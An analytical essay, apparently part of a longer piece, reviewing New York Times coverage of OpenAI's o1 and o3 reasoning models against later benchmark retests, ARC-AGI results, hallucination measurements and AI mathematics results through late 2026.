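The o3 that customers received in April 2025 was a different model from the one in Metz's December story. OpenAI confirmed this to the testers, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) describes the changes. OpenAI had tuned the released version for chat and other products. It could handle images but could not use as much computing power as the December version. OpenAI had not trained it directly on the ARC puzzles, although its training data probably included some that were online.

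On ARC-AGI-1, the released o3 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize refused to count that score because the puzzles a model finishes first tend to be the easy ones. Counting the missing answers as wrong would lower the score to about 30%.

Epoch AI ran the released o3 on FrontierMath the same month and got about 10%, compared with the 25.2% OpenAI had reported. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting tools or a different selection of problems. The ARC retest makes more computing power a likely cause, but the model had also changed, and nobody has separated the causes. Even if the December figures were all accurate, customers may have learned little from them about the product.

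This was the second time OpenAI had announced one model's scores and sold another. The stronger model it announced in September 2024 reached customers within three months, but the December version of o3 never did.

### The Times's puzzle article

The Times published the ARC result three months late, on 26 March 2025, in *Will A.I. Soon Outsmart Humans? Play This Puzzle to Find Out*, which included puzzles that readers could try. Metz's authorship is unconfirmed because neither of two summaries, Best of AI's *Will A.I. Soon Outsmart Humans?* (2025) and UIC Law Library's *Are You Smarter Than AI?*, names the reporter.

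Going by the summaries, the article included much of what the December story lacked. It explained the puzzles, reported the 87.5% score, and noted that o3 had not qualified for ARC Prize's award because it cost too much and was not open source. It also covered ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles that ARC Prize had launched two days earlier. A percentage can't show what the test measures, so letting readers solve a puzzle themselves was a good choice.

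UIC Law Library gives the cost of testing o3 as nearly $1.5 million. This matches the first published cost of the cheaper runs, multiplied by 172, for all 500 puzzles that o3 attempted. The 100 puzzles behind the 87.5% score would have cost about $342,000 at the same price. According to Best of AI's summary, o3 surpassed human performance, which is true if the human level is 85%, the bar that UIC Law Library describes as "smart" performance. But two people who took ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, according to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*.

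The article also came out three weeks before o3 went on sale, so it could not include the retest. The product scored lower than the article had reported.

### The same tests in late 2026

Later models have beaten every o3 score, whether Metz reported it or left it out, for which newer results are available. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports that GPT-5, released in August 2025, got 94.6% on the 2025 AIME. By then an experimental OpenAI model had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*. Metz's phrase "qualifying exam" had brought that contest to mind, but it requires written proofs, and the gold-medal score came ten months after his story. Exams with answer keys can no longer measure the best models. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that in September 2026,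 GPT-6 Astra resolved or made "substantial progress" on mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, only three points above the December o3. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounted that September in *SWE-bench Verified*. Some of the benchmark's problems had appeared in models' training data, which inflates scores, and many of the automated tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. Either fault could have affected the 71.7% and 48.9% behind Metz's "over 20 per cent", and there is no simple way to correct for them.

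Models took longest to score well on ARC-AGI-2. When the test launched, ARC Prize (2025) reported that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, while reasoning models scored in the single digits. The average person gets 60%, according to the May 2025 forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. That year's prize competition drew 1,455 teams, and the best entry scored 24%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

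By then, ARC Prize had moved on to ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to play unfamiliar video games, as Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* describes. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on this test with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results Mowshowitz quoted.

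## The doubts he included and the claims about human-level AI

Metz followed the one test result in his September story with a warning. Standardised tests are "not always a good judge" of how a technology performs in the real world, he wrote, and a system that can answer a mathematics question might still struggle to teach mathematics. Angela Fan of Meta then made the same point: "There is a difference between problem solving and assistance." The syndicated texts contain these cautions:

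| Caution | September story, on o1 | December story, on o3 |
|---|---|---|
| The system still makes mistakes and hallucinates | Metz; Szymon Sidor of OpenAI (mistakes only) | Metz |
| It may not reason as people do | Metz | None |
| Test scores may not carry over to real use | Metz | None |
| Solving a problem differs from helping a student | Angela Fan of Meta | None |
| Answers can be expensive | None | Metz |
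| At least one OpenAI programmer can still beat it | None | Sam Altman of OpenAI |

Sidor's admission also promoted the system. In the Deccan Herald's text, Sidor said it "is not going to be perfect" but that users could trust it to work harder and to be right more often. Fan worked for a competitor, but her remark applies to all models that reason, including her employer's. It also qualifies Metz's earlier suggestion in the story that such systems could improve automated tutors. Metz repeated that suggestion in December, and nobody in the syndicated text qualified it.

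### AGI on 20 December 2024

Neither syndicated text mentions AGI, though others were arguing about it on the day OpenAI announced o3. Goldman (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'* that o3's score on the ARC puzzles immediately led some people to ask whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Noam Brown of OpenAI posted that "we have every reason to believe this trajectory will continue".

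François Chollet, who designed the puzzles, said in the ARC Prize post that o3 was not artificial general intelligence (AGI). It still failed some very easy tasks, and early testing suggested that it might score under 30% on the next version of the puzzles, where a smart person would get over 95% without training. The released o3 scored 3% on that version. Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for machines.

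Chollet also offered an explanation of how o3 worked, which he called speculation because OpenAI had not described the mechanism. He thought it searched through many possible chains of thought, probably with a second model rating how promising each one was. A computer can test a program by running it, but it can't test steps written in English that way, so the search would depend on ratings that may be wrong on unfamiliar problems.

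Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, objected to the quality of the evidence. The next day, in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*, he called the presentation "a carefully curated demo" and wrote that nobody outside OpenAI had tested the model, with the arguable exception of Chollet and a partner. He objected that the demo covered mathematics, coding and puzzles, where a company can generate practice problems in advance, and nothing open-ended. He also recalled that OpenAI had demonstrated a tutor with the educator Sal Khan in May, and that as far as he knew the public still could not test it.

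Marcus also argued that OpenAI would have called o3 "GPT-5" if it worked well on most kinds of problems. That is only a guess about marketing, but his main objection held up, because the o3 that customers eventually received was a different model.

Metz had good reasons to leave out the enthusiasts, who relied heavily on one puzzle test whose designer, Chollet, had already rejected their conclusion. Leaving out Chollet himself is harder to defend. He had tested o3, and Goldman included his answer in a story published that afternoon. He did not work for OpenAI and considered the model a breakthrough but not AGI, so he could have been the outside expert that the syndicated story lacks.

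The subject also mattered to Metz's sources. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalled a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him and "Szymon", presumably Sidor, that they would see "machines meaningfully smarter than ourselves in our lifetime". They wondered how to alert people. Pachocki and Sidor showed Metz an acrostic a year later, but the syndicated story did not cover where they expected the technology to lead.

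### The slowdown article

In the week of the o3 announcement, the Times published a far more sceptical article, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *Is tech industry already on cusp of artificial intelligence slowdown?* The reprint has no byline, but Metz probably wrote the article with his colleague Tripp Mickle. A sentence on how models learn from mathematics problems closely matches one in his o1 story. The article probably came out just before the o3 announcement, since it mentions o1 but not o3 and refers to a funding round that the data company Databricks announced "on Tuesday", which was 17 December.

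The reporters interviewed 20 executives and researchers and found a widespread belief that AI companies had used up most of the digital text on the internet. Companies had relied on the "scaling laws" since 2020, when a paper by the physicist Jared Kaplan showed that language models improved steadily as they learned from more data. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Times, "Everyone in the industry is seeing diminishing returns." He expected existing techniques to keep improving AI in some ways, but thought matching the human brain would take entirely new ideas. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had said in a speech the week before, "We've achieved peak data, and there'll be no more."

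The argument is incomplete. As Goldman noted, the scaling laws relate performance to model size and computing power as well as data, so a shortage of text limits only one of the three factors.

The reporters then described the method behind o1, in which models learn by trial and error from material they generate themselves. Dylan Patel, chief analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, said such methods "only work in areas where things are empirically true, like math and science". He thought the humanities, the arts and moral problems would be much harder. His point follows from how the training works, because moral dilemmas have no agreed answers to check a model's attempts against.

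The optimists gave fewer reasons. Altman said progress would continue at the same pace, with some changes to old techniques, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was also confident. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia said the evidence still showed gains and demand for Nvidia's equipment was "really great". Rachel Peterson, a vice president at Meta, said of the possible slowdown, "We have had to grapple with this. Is this thing real or not?"

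Most of these people had money at stake. TIME pointed out in late 2024 that companies such as Anthropic had bet their futures on rapid progress, while Sutskever's new company had less money and computing power than its rivals and so had a reason to play down the importance of size. Jaime Sevilla, director of Epoch AI, gave TIME a more useful reason to doubt the slowdown. GPT-4 had come out 33 months after GPT-3, and only 19 months had passed since GPT-4's release, so a lull was normal.

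o3 appeared within days of the Times article. Goldman took it as evidence that AI had not yet reached its limits. But Chollet wrote that no amount of extra computing power would have got the same results from GPT-4, and that further progress depended on new ideas, much as Hassabis had said. Hassabis could thus be right about the old method while Altman was right about the pace. The prediction that fared worst was in a column that Advisor Perspectives (2024) posted on the day of the o3 announcement, which said that AI progress in 2025 seemed almost certain to slow, "possibly to a crawl".

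If Metz did work on the slowdown article, he already knew of Patel's warning when he wrote about o3. Both results in the o3 story were for programming, where a computer can check the work. By adding a sentence from Patel, Metz could have told readers why the gains might not extend to their own jobs.

### Results where a computer can check the answer, and where it can't

The first serious test of Patel's limit was the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025, which asks for proofs that a program can't check by comparing a single number. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's experimental model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours each, without tools or the internet, and three former medallists marked its proofs. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Of the 630 human contestants, 26 scored higher.

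Sheryl Hsu, one of the researchers, said earlier reasoning models were good at tasks that are easy to verify. Her team, she said, had worked on grading "outputs that aren't single answers", which extended the method somewhat beyond what o1 had shown. But her colleague Alex Wei said they had chosen mathematics because people can agree on whether a proof is correct, while agreeing about a poem is harder.

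In 2026 AI moved from competition problems to famous unsolved ones. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, saying that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. In November he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

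Axios reported that an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude had improved on decades-old work on the Riemann hypothesis, a problem dating from 1859. It coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. A proof of the hypothesis itself, also produced with AI, followed in November.

These results rule out a general slowdown, but they do not refute Patel's view. Both Navier–Stokes proofs have versions that a computer can check line by line, and he expected the method to work in subjects where answers can be checked this way.

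Evidence from other subjects is more mixed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it. The test is small and the experts' own preferences may be unreliable, but models that had become much better at mathematics did not show a matching gain in research judgement.

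In *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Fried (2026) reports that OpenAI has shown a video of the model formatting a legal contract and says it can also fill out a draft tax return. These are useful office tasks, though a reviewer can check much of the work against rules. Fried adds that it remains to be seen how well the model can do advanced work without critical errors.

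### Hallucinations in o3 and later models

In September 2024 Metz wrote that o1 "could alleviate" chatbots' flaws, which included making things up. In May 2025 he reported that this problem had grown worse. Newser's *A Big Problem for AI* (2025) credits the May article to Metz and Karen Weise, and IEEE ComSoc reproduced much of its text.

Their main evidence came from OpenAI. On PersonQA, a test of questions about public figures, o3 hallucinated 33% of the time, more than twice as often as o1, and the smaller o4-mini hallucinated 48% of the time. On SimpleQA, which asks more general questions, the rates were 44% for o1, 51% for o3 and 79% for o4-mini. Little in Metz's December caution suggested that o3 would hallucinate more often than the model it replaced.

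A model can have a higher rate on such tests because it can answer fewer of the questions correctly, or because it less often declines to answer the ones it can't. Another test in the article, run by the company Vectara, avoids part of this ambiguity by giving chatbots the facts in a news article and asking for a summary. The rate of invented information had fallen to 1% or 2% for the best systems, but it was 6.8% for o3 and 14.3% for DeepSeek's R1.

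The reporters offered two possible causes. Laura Perez-Beltrachini, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, said that models trained this way focus on one task and "start forgetting about others". Errors may also compound, because a model that works in steps can make a mistake at each one. Neither explanation had been established, and OpenAI said it needed more research. Its spokeswoman, Gaby Raila, said that hallucinations "are not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models" and that the company was working to reduce them. Amr Awadallah, Vectara's chief executive, said that "despite our best efforts, they will always hallucinate."

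Later results support both of them. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it measures the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right, answers 18 wrongly and declines 12 has a rate of 18 ÷ 30, or 60%, though it gave false answers to only 18% of the questions. These rates therefore can't be compared directly with the ones Metz and Weise reported.

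Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* put the rate in October 2026 at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The next month, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. This spread suggests that developers have a good deal of control over how readily a model guesses, as Raila implied, though none of these models has reached zero. The Olympiad model had done better in 2025, when it gave no answer to the sixth problem, which Wei took as an early sign of a model "knowing what it doesn't know".

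Users may still find the remaining errors harder to spot. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reported in May 2026 that plausible mistakes in polished prose were becoming a bigger problem than obvious hallucinations. Dan Klein, the Berkeley computer scientist whom the Times had quoted on reasoning, told Axios that the systems were "plausibility engines" because their makers optimise them for qualities such as helpfulness and speed, which are not the same as truth.

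### The case against AGI arriving soon

By early 2025, AI executives were talking openly about AGI. Altman wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and Amodei said AGI could come as early as 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers saw such claims as marketing that helped justify enormous spending.

Metz took the researchers' side in *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Anytime Soon*. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Radically unpredictable times* (2025) noted that the Times published the article on 16 May 2025, a day after a piece about a forecast of AI domination by 2027. Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* quotes the article at length.

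Metz argued that predictions of AGI extrapolate from benchmarks, which cover only a small part of what people do. AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing system, beat people at a game with a few fixed rules, but the real world has no such limits and machines struggle with the unexpected. He concluded that AGI will need at least one big new idea, which "could arrive tomorrow" but would then take the industry years to develop. Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere, said that today's systems predict the next word or pixel, which is "very different from what you and I do". The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker called these systems "very impressive gadgets".

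The point about benchmarks is sound. Frosst's description is weaker. Reasoning models also learn from rewards for correct answers, as Metz had explained in his o1 story, and predicting one word at a time does not by itself limit what a system can work out. Pinker said no machine could solve every problem automatically, but AGI as people usually define it only has to match human beings.

Metz also cited a survey in which more than three-quarters of AI researchers said that "the methods used to build today's technology" were unlikely to lead to AGI. According to TechSpot, the question was narrower, and 76% of 475 researchers doubted that adding more computing power and data to current models would be enough to reach AGI. Someone could give that answer and still expect a new training method to produce AGI within a few years.

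In *AI #117*, Zvi Mowshowitz attacked the article and called its arguments "zombie" arguments. Metz had written that scientists had no hard evidence that machines could recognise irony or feel empathy. Mowshowitz replied that AI was already superhuman at recognising irony and at expressing empathy, for instance in a doctor's bedside manner. He gave no evidence in that passage, and expressing empathy is not the same as feeling it. He also accused Metz of claiming that AI would "never" do things it already did, but Metz had acknowledged that the missing idea might come at any time.

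Mowshowitz had a better point about authority, which he took from a post by Alexander Berger. Metz introduced Frosst as a former student of the field's most revered researcher, so a reader would assume that the researcher shared Frosst's doubts. That researcher was Geoffrey Hinton, and the article linked to a story about him leaving Google to warn of the dangers of AI.

Metz also wrote that machines "typically repeat or enhance what they have seen before". Mathematical results from 2026 have made that claim much harder to defend. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduced a completely new construction.

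His remark that identifying AGI is "essentially a matter of opinion" has held up better. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Fried, Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Marcus had predicted in 2024 that companies would soon claim AGI and that almost nobody would define it. Astra's successor still fell short of Chollet's standard that November because it had not mastered the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, in which people can solve every level.

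The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2027 forecast, sets more specific milestones. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed development. They put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 between 35% and 65%. If the first forecast is right, AI that can replace the best researchers will arrive less than three years after Metz's article.
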